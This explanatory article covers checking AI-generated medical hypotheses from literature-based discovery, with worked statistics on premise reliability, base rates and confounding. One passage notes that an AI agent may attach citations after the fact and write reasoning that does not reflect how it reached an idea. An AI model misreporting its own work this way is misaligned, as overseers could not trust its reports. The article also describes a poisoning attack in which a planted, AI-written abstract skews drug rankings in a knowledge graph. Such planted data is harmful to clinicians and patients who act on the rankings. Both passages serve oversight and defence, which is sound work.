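# Checking AI claims of hidden connections across separate medical studies

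## How a medical link is inferred from separate studies

Literature-based discovery means inferring a link that no paper has stated by combining findings from separate papers. In medicine the link is usually between a disease and a drug, nutrient or gene. The practice goes back to 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes constrict too strongly in the cold. Swanson based his argument entirely on papers other people had published, without treating patients or running an experiment. AI systems now make many such inferences. The overseer of such a system is the clinician, funder, regulator or research lead who decides whether to act on its output, and they have to judge claims that nobody has yet tested.

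Swanson's argument drew on two groups of papers: about 25 on how fish oil affects blood and blood vessels, and another 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. Three measurements connected the groups. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, describe two: blood viscosity (how thick the blood is) and platelet aggregation (the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot). Raynaud's patients tend to have high values of both, and eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, lowers both. The third was vascular reactivity, or how readily vessels tighten. Fish oil seemed to shift all three in the direction that might help Raynaud's patients.

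Nobody had put this in print, perhaps because the two groups of articles did not cite each other and other papers did not cite them together. Ten years later, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, blamed specialization. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into smaller fields, each with a readable number of papers, but the number of possible connections between fields then grows much faster than the number of papers. They acknowledged that a search of the printed record cannot rule out that some physician had the idea and never wrote it down. According to Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, Swanson found the fish oil connection by accident and only afterwards went looking for more, reading hundreds of papers to find the next one.

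### The ABC model

The form of the argument is now known as the ABC model. If some papers link A to B, and other papers link B to C, then A may be linked to C. In Swanson's case A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity (or either of the other two measurements) and C is Raynaud's disease. Each published finding, A to B or B to C, is a premise. The connection from A to C is a candidate link until someone tests it. Written as a set, the candidates for a starting term *a* are:

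candidates(*a*) = { *c* : for some *b*, papers report *a*–*b* and papers report *b*–*c*, but no paper reports *a*–*c* }

The conclusion is only that A may be associated with C, and readers can easily miss the "may". Thilakaratne and colleagues call the model a syllogism that "deduces" an association between A and C, but Aamot points out that it is not a valid syllogism. Swanson and Smalheiser did not present it as one. They wrote that the aim was to draw attention to an unnoticed association that might deserve investigation, not to prove it.

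"Linked to" can describe quite different relationships. One of the seven examples that Swanson and Smalheiser list is a causal chain in which arginine, an amino acid, stimulates the release of growth hormone, which raises blood levels of somatomedin C. Another connects sleep with phospholipases, a family of enzymes, through substances (the B terms) such as tumor necrosis factor, which promote sleep and also stimulate phospholipases. This pattern doesn't require phospholipases to have any effect on sleep, and Swanson and Smalheiser suggested experiments to find out whether they do. A candidate link can also point to a possible harm. Clinical and epidemiological studies had provided tentative evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, protects against Alzheimer's disease, but one indirect connection raised the possibility that it could worsen patients' cognitive problems.

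Open discovery is a search for unknown Cs that starts from A alone, as when a company asks what else its drug might treat. Closed discovery starts from both A and C and is a search for the Bs that could explain a connection between them. Authors assign the letters differently (Swanson and Smalheiser start from the disease, which they call C, and search for A), but the inference is the same in either direction.

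Closed discovery is often called hypothesis testing, which can badly mislead an overseer. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains that "testing" in this field means a partly automated search of the literature for supporting evidence, and that independent experiments, such as clinical trials, are still necessary afterwards. A search that looks only for connections will usually find some. Wren and colleagues observed in 2004, as cited by Aamot, that most biomedical concepts lie within a few steps of any other.

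### One run, step by step

Swanson and Smalheiser built the program Arrowsmith to speed up the search, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. Aamot describes how the original version worked. Suppose a user starts from magnesium.

The program first searches for papers with "magnesium" in the title in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, which held about 8 million records in 1996. It keeps only the titles, which Swanson regarded as the most compact statement of what a paper found. It then breaks the titles into a list of distinct words, each a possible B. One might be "epilepsy", since researchers have used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of that disease.

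Most of the list is useless, so the next step is to filter it. A stop list of about 5,000 words removes general vocabulary. Thilakaratne and colleagues report that the stop list had grown to nearly 9,500 words by 2006. The program also drops any word that is relatively less frequent in the magnesium titles than in MEDLINE as a whole, and the user removes any remaining words that look unsuitable. Bekhuis explains that filtering is needed because two literatures can appear connected merely because all of medicine shares a language. Later systems added filters by category. DAD, for instance, lets the user accept only pharmacological substances as Cs, while LitLinker removes terms that are too broad ("disease") and pairs that are too closely related to be interesting ("migraine" and "headache").

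For each surviving B, the program searches MEDLINE again for titles that contain it, then extracts and filters words as before. The remaining words are the possible Cs. Papers have associated epilepsy with migraine, so "migraine" can be one of them. Most systems then delete any C that the literature already mentions together with A, because that link would not be new.

Arrowsmith ranks the remaining C terms by how many different B terms connect each one to A. Swanson had found eleven connections between magnesium and migraine through his own reading. But if nearly all terms are within a few steps of each other, a raw count favors terms that are common throughout the literature. Wren and colleagues proposed comparing the observed number of connections with the number expected in a random network, given how many other terms each intermediate term is connected to.

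In the last step, a person reads the papers behind "epilepsy" and decides whether the two sets of papers are discussing the same thing, and whether a connection through it makes medical sense. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this required a high level of subject expertise, and that the ambiguity of ordinary language made it hard to automate. The software found the pieces, but a person still drew the inference. In later systems, the software does more of that work.

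### Four kinds of link, and what an overseer can inspect

The oldest systems link two words when they appear in the same titles or abstracts more often than some threshold, or more often than chance would predict. Some systems replaced raw words with standard terms. BITOLA, one of the tools that Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues survey in an essay for the OECD, uses the subject headings that the National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. Standard terms handle synonyms but can introduce errors. When the developers of DAD tried to reproduce Swanson's magnesium and migraine result, the tool that converted text into concepts treated "mg" (milligram) as magnesium, which made the result better than it should have been.

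An overseer can check a co-occurrence system quite easily. The web version of Arrowsmith ranks the B terms and, for each one, displays the titles containing A and B beside the titles containing B and C. However, a co-occurrence doesn't record how the two terms are related. A title reporting that fish oil changed blood viscosity would count the same as one reporting that it didn't. The overseer has to read the papers to find out what relationship they report.

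A second generation of systems extracts statements from text. SemRep, the most common tool in this work, uses linguistic rules to reduce a sentence to a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "eicosapentaenoic acid – decreases – blood viscosity". Aamot traces the change to Hristovski and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that co-occurrence systems did not explain how A and C were related and produced many spurious relations. With extracted statements, the overseer has a verb and a direction, and can compare each statement with its source sentence.

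That comparison is useful because three slots hold little information. In the arginine example, the published premise was that *infused* arginine stimulates growth hormone, while the hypothesis was about arginine taken by mouth. "Arginine – stimulates – growth hormone" fits both and omits the difference. Dose and patient group can be lost in the same way. Some tools recover a little of this information. Influence Search, another system in the OECD essay, weights each relation by how often papers discuss it and how much their authors hedge. Aamot reports a different objection from Smalheiser, that reasoning over explicit relations leads to small steps from what is already known, whereas human discoveries tend to come from analogies and more abstract similarities.

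Joining many such statements gives a knowledge graph, a database of entities such as drugs, genes and diseases connected by typed relations. The relations can come from curated databases as well as papers. A link in the graph is a path from A to C, which can pass through three or four intermediates, more than the original model allowed. An overseer can follow the path and ask for the source of each step, but a longer path has more steps that could be wrong.

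Many graph systems train a neural network to predict which unconnected entities should be connected, and output a score rather than reasoning along paths. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a 2021 project that ranked existing drugs for COVID-19 in this way. Because physicians evaluating such proposals may find the rationale hard to interpret, they suggest running an Arrowsmith-style closed search between the drug and the disease to supply an explanation. But a path found afterwards is a plausible route between the two, and may have little to do with why the network scored the drug highly.

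AI agents, which the OECD essay mentions only as a future possibility, now exist. Examples include Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. A user gives a language model a goal in plain words, and the model runs searches, reads abstracts or whole papers, and writes an argument for a hypothesis, with citations. Because the model describes the link in its own words, it can include the dose and patient group that a three-part statement leaves out, and it can base the link on an analogy. These systems therefore partly address Smalheiser's objection.

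An AI agent's output is the easiest to read and, in some respects, the hardest to check. The overseer has the prose, the cited papers and, if the developer keeps one, a log of what the agent searched for and opened. There may be no ranked list of the intermediate concepts (Bs) that the agent rejected. A premise can come from the model's training and not from any paper it retrieved, so its citation may be missing or may have been added to fit. The written reasoning also may not describe how the model reached the idea. A wrong link from an older system often looks odd on the page, but an agent can surround one with competent paragraphs, so that the overseer can find the fault only by opening the sources.

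### What it means for a claim to hold up

A report that a proposed link "held up" can mean any of five things, and much of the disagreement about how well these systems work comes from confusing these meanings.

The least demanding requirement is that the claim represents its sources accurately. Even careful researchers can get this wrong. Thilakaratne and colleagues give Swanson's hypothesis as "Raynaud can be cured using fish oil", but Swanson's wording in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) was "might benefit". Any further inference from the review's wording would start from a premise that Swanson's wording does not support.

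A claim can also hold up in the sense that no earlier paper states it. This novelty is hard to establish because a search of titles and abstracts misses anything that appears only in the body of a paper. Smalheiser and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a hypothesis further from current knowledge is more surprising but less likely to be true. They give the example of the steroid dexamethasone. If it helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too, but no specialist needs a computer to suggest that.

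Developers also use a method called time slicing, in which they give a system only papers from before some date and check whether later papers contain the links it proposed. This measures whether scientists went on to write about a link, but they also write about ideas that fail.

The evidence is stronger when researchers test the drug in cells or animals, or measure a physiological response in people, and see the predicted effect. The effect may still be too small to matter to a patient, or absent in patients with the disease.

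The fifth meaning, the one most people assume, is that patients benefit. In a trial, people who receive the treatment do better on something they care about than people who do not receive it. Fish oil quickly reached a trial in 32 patients, published in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989).

A claim can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are quoted accurately, and a treatment can help patients even if the argument for it relies on a misreading of a paper.

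Swanson's 1989 letter used the fish oil trial to support a broader claim, that separate literatures are potential sources of new knowledge. One good case is enough to show potential, but an overseer can't tell how often the method is right from one good case or from a longer list of them. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main research groups and a few others, and add that experiments have confirmed some of them. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many of the 25 were tested, and how many candidates the groups considered and set aside before publishing.

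### Precision, false-positive rate and false discovery proportion

Three fractions describe how often a method is right or wrong. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 candidate links are true, and a test accepts or rejects each one. The test could be an expert's opinion, a ranking cut-off or a laboratory assay.

| | Test accepts | Test rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link is true | 60 | 40 | 100 |
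| Link is false | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted links that are true (60 out of 150, or 40%). The false discovery proportion is the share of accepted links that are false (90 out of 150, or 60%). These two always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of all false links that the test accepts (90 out of 900, or 10%).

People confuse the false-positive rate with the false discovery proportion because both have the same numerator, here 90 mistakes, and because "a 10% false-positive rate" sounds as if one positive result in ten is false. In this example, six in ten are. The false-positive rate divides the mistakes by all the false links, while the false discovery proportion divides them by all the links the test accepted. An overseer judging an accepted claim needs the false discovery proportion, but descriptions of a test on its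 own usually give the false-positive rate.

You cannot convert between the false-positive rate and the false discovery proportion, the share of accepted links that are false, without knowing the base rate, the share of all candidates that were true before any test. Suppose a test accepts 60% of true links and 10% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are true, it accepts 60 true links and 90 false ones, so the false discovery proportion is 60%. If 500 are true, it accepts 300 true links and 50 false ones, and the proportion falls to about 14%, although the false-positive rate is still 10%.

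## How many proposed links should be expected to be false

Before looking at the biology, an overseer can estimate how likely a candidate link is to be false. The estimate depends on whether each premise is true, whether the system read each premise correctly, how many candidates it searched, and the base rate. Researchers have argued at length about the reliability of published findings, tested reading accuracy on samples of text, and counted candidates. The base rate matters most, but researchers have the least data on it.

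### Whether the published premises are true

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. The arithmetic is the same as in the table of 1,000 candidate links above, applied to published findings. Let *R* be the number of true hypotheses that a field tests for each false one. A study's power, written 1 − β, is the chance that it detects a true effect. The significance level α, usually 5%, is the chance that a false hypothesis produces a statistically significant result anyway. Then

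share of significant findings that are true = (1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α)

For a trial with 80% power, in a field where half the hypotheses are true (*R* = 1), this gives 0.80/0.85, or 94%. Ioannidis then allowed for bias, such as selective reporting, by assuming that some analyses that should have been negative are published as positive. If 10% of them are, the trial's figure falls to 85%. Ioannidis estimated that a finding from a small early-phase trial has about a one in four chance of being true, and one from a large exploratory epidemiological study about one in five. For searches that test a thousand false relationships for each true one, the chance is close to 0.1%.

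Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but found the proof that most are false partly circular. They argued that even a meta-analysis can supply only modest evidence under the model, so findings from most kinds of study could never reach a 50% chance of being true. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answered that the equations work with any significance level, and that findings from most smaller, non-randomized studies would probably stay below 50% even without bias.

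Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, complained that most such counterarguments replace one set of assumptions with another. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading journals. When a hypothesis is false, its significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while those of true hypotheses bunch near zero. The relative size of the even part therefore estimates the share of findings that are false, which came to 14%. This share is a false discovery proportion, although Jager and Leek call it the "rate of false positives".

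The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that researchers often adjust an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05, so that the p-values no longer follow the assumed pattern. Leek (2013) responded with simulations of selective reporting in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper*. Gelman also had a more basic objection, which applied to Ioannidis as much as to Jager and Leek. He argued in *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017) that sorting findings into true and false is a mistake because a statistical claim is only loosely tied to a scientific hypothesis. This matters for literature-based discovery because a claim such as "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" might hold at one dose and fail at another, and a link built on it needs the right dose.

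Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, tried to fix several of the problems that critics had raised. They used only clinical trials, took one p-value per abstract, and estimated the largest share of significant results that could be false positives. Suppose 30 of every 100 tests are significant at the 5% threshold. In the worst case, every true effect is detected, so all 70 negative results come from false hypotheses. Those 70 are 95% of the false hypotheses tested. The other 5%, between three and four tests, are false positives, or about 12% of the 30 significant results. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated a maximum of 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%).

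Ioannidis's figures and Jager and Leek's both imply that about 85% of findings from well-run trials in leading journals are true. Their figures for observational studies differ sharply. Jager and Leek estimated that only 11% of the findings in an epidemiology journal were false, whereas Ioannidis's figure for exploratory epidemiology implies about 80%. Part of the gap may arise because p-values don't detect confounding. An association that a confounder produces is real in the data and can have a tiny p-value, so Jager and Leek's method would count it as true.

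Many premises in literature-based discovery are findings about mechanisms in cells and animals, and in cancer research many such findings have failed to replicate. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed 50, partly because of missing methods and unshared data and materials. Of 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers, 39 (40%) met at least three of five criteria for replication. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Seven of the 97 were statistically significant in the opposite direction, which for a proposed treatment could mean that the drug changes the B term the wrong way.

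Errington and colleagues caution that a failed replication does not show that a finding is false, and a successful one does not show that it is valid, so 40% isn't an estimate of the share that are true. They also cite lower figures from the drug companies Bayer and Amgen, which confirmed 25% and 11% of the promising studies they tried to repeat, though the companies released few details. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of motor neuron disease where earlier research had reported benefits, and found no effect from any of them.

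Premises that other groups have replicated deserve more trust. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that each successful replication raises the probability that a finding is true. It also cites a genetics survey in which only six of the 166 gene–disease associations studied three or more times replicated consistently.

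### Retracted, fabricated and planted papers

The estimates so far concern errors that arise in ordinary research, but a fabricated paper can report any result and any p-value. Retraction only partly solves the problem. If a journal retracts a paper that was used to build a knowledge graph, the extracted statement stays in the graph until someone removes it. A language model that learned the claim in training has no single record to delete.

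Someone may also plant a misleading paper. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, Scorpius, which showed that a single malicious abstract written by a language model can distort the ranking of drugs for a disease in a graph built from the literature. Average reliability doesn't measure this risk, because an attacker chooses which candidate to target, while ordinary errors are spread across all of them. Links that rest on very few papers are presumably the easiest to distort, and searches for unnoticed connections tend to find such links. Viviers and colleagues took the finding as a reason to record which paper supports each statement and to audit the evidence before using it.

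### Whether the system read the premises correctly

A true finding is useless as a premise if the software misreads it. According to *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, the extraction tool SemRep splits the text into sentences, resolves abbreviations, matches noun phrases to standard medical concepts, and then applies rules to find the relation between them. A wrong match at an early stage, such as reading "mg" as magnesium, carries through to the final statement.

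A relation extraction tool's precision is the share of its extracted statements that match the source text. In *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020) evaluated one such tool, SemRep, on a hand-annotated collection and on a standard benchmark of causal relationships between chemicals and diseases. The resulting scores depend on how strictly the evaluators define a match and which relations they include. A figure for one relation, such as "causes", may not apply to another, such as "inhibits".

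Two systems can extract largely different premises from the same papers if they use different tools to read them. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, ran SemRep, ReVerb and a set of rules based on the Stanford parser over papers from 2006 to 2010, and collected the pairs of concepts that each tool reported as newly related. Together the tools reported almost 2 million pairs. At least two tools agreed on 98,747 pairs (5%), and all three on 4,106 (0.2%). Much of the disagreement arises because the tools miss relations, not because they misread them. ReVerb, for instance, looks for relations built around a verb, and most titles of medical papers don't have one.

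Preiss and colleagues also describe a run in which SemRep's statements correctly connected Raynaud's disease to fish oil, but the linking terms (Bs) were "patient" and "volunteer helper", which don't explain the connection. This run would have counted as a success if scored by rediscoveries. Blood viscosity was missing because the underlying vocabulary lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate concepts, and it appeared only after the researchers merged the synonyms.

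### Both premises together

Suppose each premise is true with probability 0.7, between the figure for trials in leading journals and the replication rate in cancer biology, and that the system reads each one correctly with probability 0.8. A premise is sound if it is both true and correctly read, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both premises are sound with probability 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31%. The result changes a lot with the inputs:

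| Chance of a correct reading | Each premise true: 85% | Each premise true: 70% | Each premise true: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 44% | 14% |
| 80% | 46% | 31% | 10% |
| 60% | 26% | 18% | 6% |

A longer path through a knowledge graph has more premises. If each premise has the same 0.56 probability of being sound, all of them are sound 18% of the time for a path with three premises and 10% for a path with four.

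This multiplication assumes that errors in the two premises are independent, and often they aren't. Premises from the same laboratory or dataset may share a flaw. When errors tend to occur together, both premises are more likely to be sound. With complete dependence, the chance would be 56% instead of 31%. Dependence can also lower the chance. If a tool always expands an ambiguous abbreviation the same way, and the two papers use it for different things, the tool will get one of them wrong. In the extreme case, the chance that both premises are sound falls to 12%. Removing links that are already published may also lower it, since some of those links will have been noticed because they followed from sound premises.

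The 31% is the chance that both premises are sound, not the chance that the link is true.

### How many candidates a search produces

Preiss and colleagues counted the candidates that the ABC model generated from MEDLINE papers published between 2000 and 2005. They defined "linked" in six ways and compared the candidates with relations that the three extraction tools found in papers from the next five years. The last column below shows the number of matches divided by the number of candidates.

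| What counts as a link between two concepts | Candidate links | Share that at least one tool found in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same abstract | 14.6 billion | 0.005% |
| Same sentence | 5.7 billion | 0.02% |
| Same title | 787 million | 0.2% |
| SemRep statement | 198 million | 0.6% |
| ReVerb statement | 92 million | 1.2% |
| Stanford parser rule | 74 million | 1.2% |

Requiring a grammatical relation between the concepts, instead of just an appearance in the same abstract, cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 74 to 196. The share of candidates that later papers report also rises, which suggests that the filter removes more bad candidates than good ones. The comparison favors the extraction tools, though, because the same three tools were used to identify the later findings.

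These counts already include some filtering. Preiss and colleagues removed 924 terms that each appeared in more than 150,000 abstracts, merged synonyms, and dropped 70 of 133 concept categories, such as languages and geographic areas. In a set of SemRep statements from 1960 to 1985, merging synonyms and dropping categories cut the candidates by about 87%, from 1.78 billion to 224 million. The same two steps removed only about two-thirds of the links based on shared abstracts.

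Even filtered results leave a great deal for one person to read. A search from a single term returns about 50,000 candidates on average with same-sentence links, and about 4,500 with SemRep. Stricter filters can also miss known discoveries. When Preiss and colleagues tried to reproduce seven published discoveries, mostly Swanson and Smalheiser's, SemRep recovered all seven, but ReVerb and the Stanford rules recovered five each. ReVerb missed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

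### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 links, of which 1% are true, and a test accepts 80% of the true links (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the false ones (its specificity). The test accepts 80 of the 100 true links and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted links that are true, is therefore 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

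odds after the test = odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and the test multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16. That gives 16 to 99, or 14%. The multiplier belongs to the test and stays the same when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Precision after the test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% |

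An accepted link is more likely true than false only if more than about 6% of proposed links are true. If only 1% are true, 90% precision would require a test that accepts fewer than one in 1,100 false links.

A wider search usually adds false candidates faster than true ones, which lowers the base rate and therefore the precision. Ioannidis describes a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a connection with schizophrenia when about ten are truly connected. With 60% power, the study would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false ones, so a variant that barely passes the usual threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being real. A 95%-specific test applied to all 198 million SemRep candidates in the table would accept nearly 10 million links even if every one were false. An overseer who hears that a link passed therefore needs to know how many others were put through the same test.

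Multiplying the 31% for sound premises by the 14% for precision would count unsound premises twice, because they are one reason the base rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a link is true 3% of the time when both premises are sound and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Then the base rate is 0.31 × 3% + 0.69 × 0.1%, or about 1%, as in the example. If the overseer confirmed both premises before applying the test, the base rate would rise from 1% to 3% and precision from 14% to 33%. That is a large gain for an afternoon of reading, but two-thirds of the accepted links would still be false.

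### Whether selection raises the base rate

In practice, candidates are filtered before anyone acts on them. Systems rank their output, good candidates often have several Bs, and a specialist picks the few worth pursuing. This selection can greatly change the result. If it reduced the 10,000 candidates to 100, including 20 true ones, the base rate would be 20%. The same test would then accept 16 true links and 4 false ones, a precision of 80%.

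The reply is correct but incomplete. An overseer who applied the 1% figure to a shortlist that experts had chosen carefully would probably be too harsh, but it is unclear by how much. Having several Bs does improve the odds: if one path has a 31% chance of being sound, at least one of three independent paths is sound 68% of the time. But two of Swanson's three Bs, blood viscosity and platelet aggregation, describe how blood behaves, and the same research groups may well have measured both, so these three Bs support a link less than three unrelated ones would.

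Viviers and colleagues found only modest agreement between their system's scores for proposed links and the judgments of human readers, and concluded that the scores could support expert judgment but not replace it. Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the links are true, since a person and a program can both prefer links that merely sound plausible.

To find out how much selection helps, researchers would have to test some of the candidates it rejects. They could draw one random sample from the whole pool and another from the shortlist, mix them so that the testers cannot tell which is which, and test every link with the same experiment. The effect of selection would be the difference between the two samples in the share of links that turn out true. To separate the effects of ranking, multiple Bs and expert choice, they would need a sample from each stage.

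The sample from the whole pool would have to be large. With a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 would contain three true links on average, and about one time in twenty it would contain none. Testing that many links in a laboratory would be expensive, and nearly all of them should fail. A cheaper first step would be for developers to publish how many candidates they generated, how many survived each filter and how many a person then set aside. This wouldn't reveal the base rate, but an overseer could see how large a search produced the link under review.

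## Confounding and other reasons two true findings give a false link

In the worked example above, a link with two sound premises was true only 3% of the time. That figure was an illustration, but a low figure is plausible. Even if both published findings are true and the software reads both correctly, A may have no effect on C, or the opposite of the proposed effect.

### How far two correlations determine a third

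Many premises are associations, meaning only that people with more A tend to have more B. A common measure is the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 (B falls in exact step as A rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both rise in exact step). If one study gives the correlation between A and B, and another gives the correlation between B and C, the limits on the third correlation are

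r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

The proof in *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits A into a part proportional to B and a remainder unrelated to B, then does the same with C. The parts proportional to B contribute r(AB) × r(BC) to the correlation between A and C. The rest depends on how the two remainders correlate. Neither study provides that correlation, because neither measured A and C in the same people.

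If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. That range is the product of the two known correlations, 0.36, plus or minus a margin of 0.64.

| Both known correlations | Lowest possible A–C correlation | Highest possible | Average, if nothing else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
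| 0.6 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.64 |

Andersen explains in *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only when their squares sum to more than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

The last column gives the best statistical argument for the ABC model. Averaged over all the ways the three variables could be arranged, the A–C correlation equals the product of the A–B and B–C correlations, so two positive correlations make a positive link more likely than not. But the expected link is weak, averaging only 0.09 when both correlations are 0.3.

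Reversals also occur in real data. Good Morning America recounts an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001 from New York Yankees batting records. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs were negatively correlated.

The limits also assume that all three correlations describe the same population, so even these wide limits may not hold if the two studies enrolled different sorts of people. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) gives ranges of this kind for variables that different studies had investigated. A positive correlation between A and C, however certain, wouldn't show that giving people A changes C.

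### Confounders and markers

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. It can also hide or reverse a real effect. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, give the example of 1,314 women, among whom 24% of the smokers had died, against 31% of the nonsmokers. The confounder was age:

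smoking ← age → death

The smokers had a lower overall death rate than the nonsmokers, but only 8% of the smokers were 65 or older, compared with 26% of the nonsmokers. Across four age groups, the smokers' odds of death ranged from equal to the nonsmokers' to 96% higher. A program that combined the overall death rates with a paper on what makes people smoke more would wrongly suggest that those factors lengthen life.

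Confounding can affect the A–B premise too. People who choose to take a supplement may also exercise more and see a doctor more often, and either habit could improve B. Such differences may explain why observational studies linked estrogen to a lower risk of dementia, a link researchers later tested in trials.

Sometimes the common cause is the disease itself, and B is a marker of how far the disease has progressed. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe pregnant women with HIV. Women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their infants. Interleukin-2, an immune-signaling protein, raises the count. But the amount of virus in the mother's body drives both the count and the infection:

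interleukin-2 → CD4 count ← amount of virus → infection of the infant

Raising a woman's CD4 count late in pregnancy would not protect the infant, whereas a drug that reduced the amount of HIV might. CD4 counts are still useful for judging how ill a patient is, so markers like this probably appear in a great many papers, where a search for B terms (the terms that link two separate sets of studies) will find them.

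The opposite error, rejecting a true link, is also possible. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% without a detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria. A closed search for an explanation through bacterial killing would have produced evidence against a treatment that worked.

### Selection and reverse causation

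The choice of whom to study can create an association that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose, in an invented example, that B and C are unrelated conditions, each affecting 10% of 10,000 people. A hospital admits everyone with either condition and a tenth of everyone else:

B → admission to hospital ← C

Of the 1,000 patients with B, 100 (10%) also have C. Of the 1,710 patients without B, 900 (53%) have C, because C is the main reason they are in the hospital. A study of these patients would correctly report that those with B are much less likely to have C. A system might then propose that any drug that raises B prevents C.

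Researchers can cause a similar problem by grouping patients according to what happened after treatment. Fleming and Powers point out that cancer patients whose tumors shrink during treatment live longer than patients whose tumors don't. The shrinkage may have extended their lives. But it may simply have identified stronger patients, who would have lived longer anyway:

tumor shrinkage ← patient's general strength → longer survival

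A premise can also have its arrow backwards. Men with prostate cancer tend to have high blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), so a drug that lowers PSA looks like a candidate treatment. But the tumor raises the PSA level, and Fleming and Powers argue that the tumor, not the PSA, causes the symptoms and deaths:

drug → PSA level ← tumor

The drug and the tumor both affect PSA but may have no other connection. A commenter on *When is correlation transitive* notes that when A and C both influence B, their correlations with B do not imply that A and C are correlated with each other.

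A and B may also be linked because B causes A. People with headaches take more painkillers, so the two are linked in survey data even though the headache came first. Measuring A before B appears helps establish the order, but less so for slow diseases, which may alter a blood value or a habit years before diagnosis.

### Other effects of the drug

Even if A improves B and B matters to patients, A may harm them by another route. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, which Fleming and Powers describe, 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease received a standard or a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Hematocrit is the share of blood volume that these cells occupy. Across both groups, each 10-point increase in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose did raise hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%,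 partly because it promoted blood clots:

higher hematocrit ← Epogen → blood clots → heart attack or death

Both premises were true in this case for the same patients at the same time, so a mismatch between two studies can't explain the result.

Two drugs can also share a B but differ in their other effects. Rosiglitazone and Jardiance both lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. According to Fleming and Powers, later trials gave evidence that rosiglitazone increases cardiovascular illness and death. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) report in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that Jardiance reduced cardiovascular deaths. An ABC search that connected drugs to heart disease through blood sugar alone would propose both drugs for the same reason.

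### Mismatched doses, times, tissues and patients

The two premises may describe different circumstances:

A → B in one setting; B → C in another

A drug might lower a protein in the blood but never reach the brain, where the protein causes damage. It might work in mice but not in people. Or it might lower the protein in one half of patients, while the protein causes damage only in the other half.

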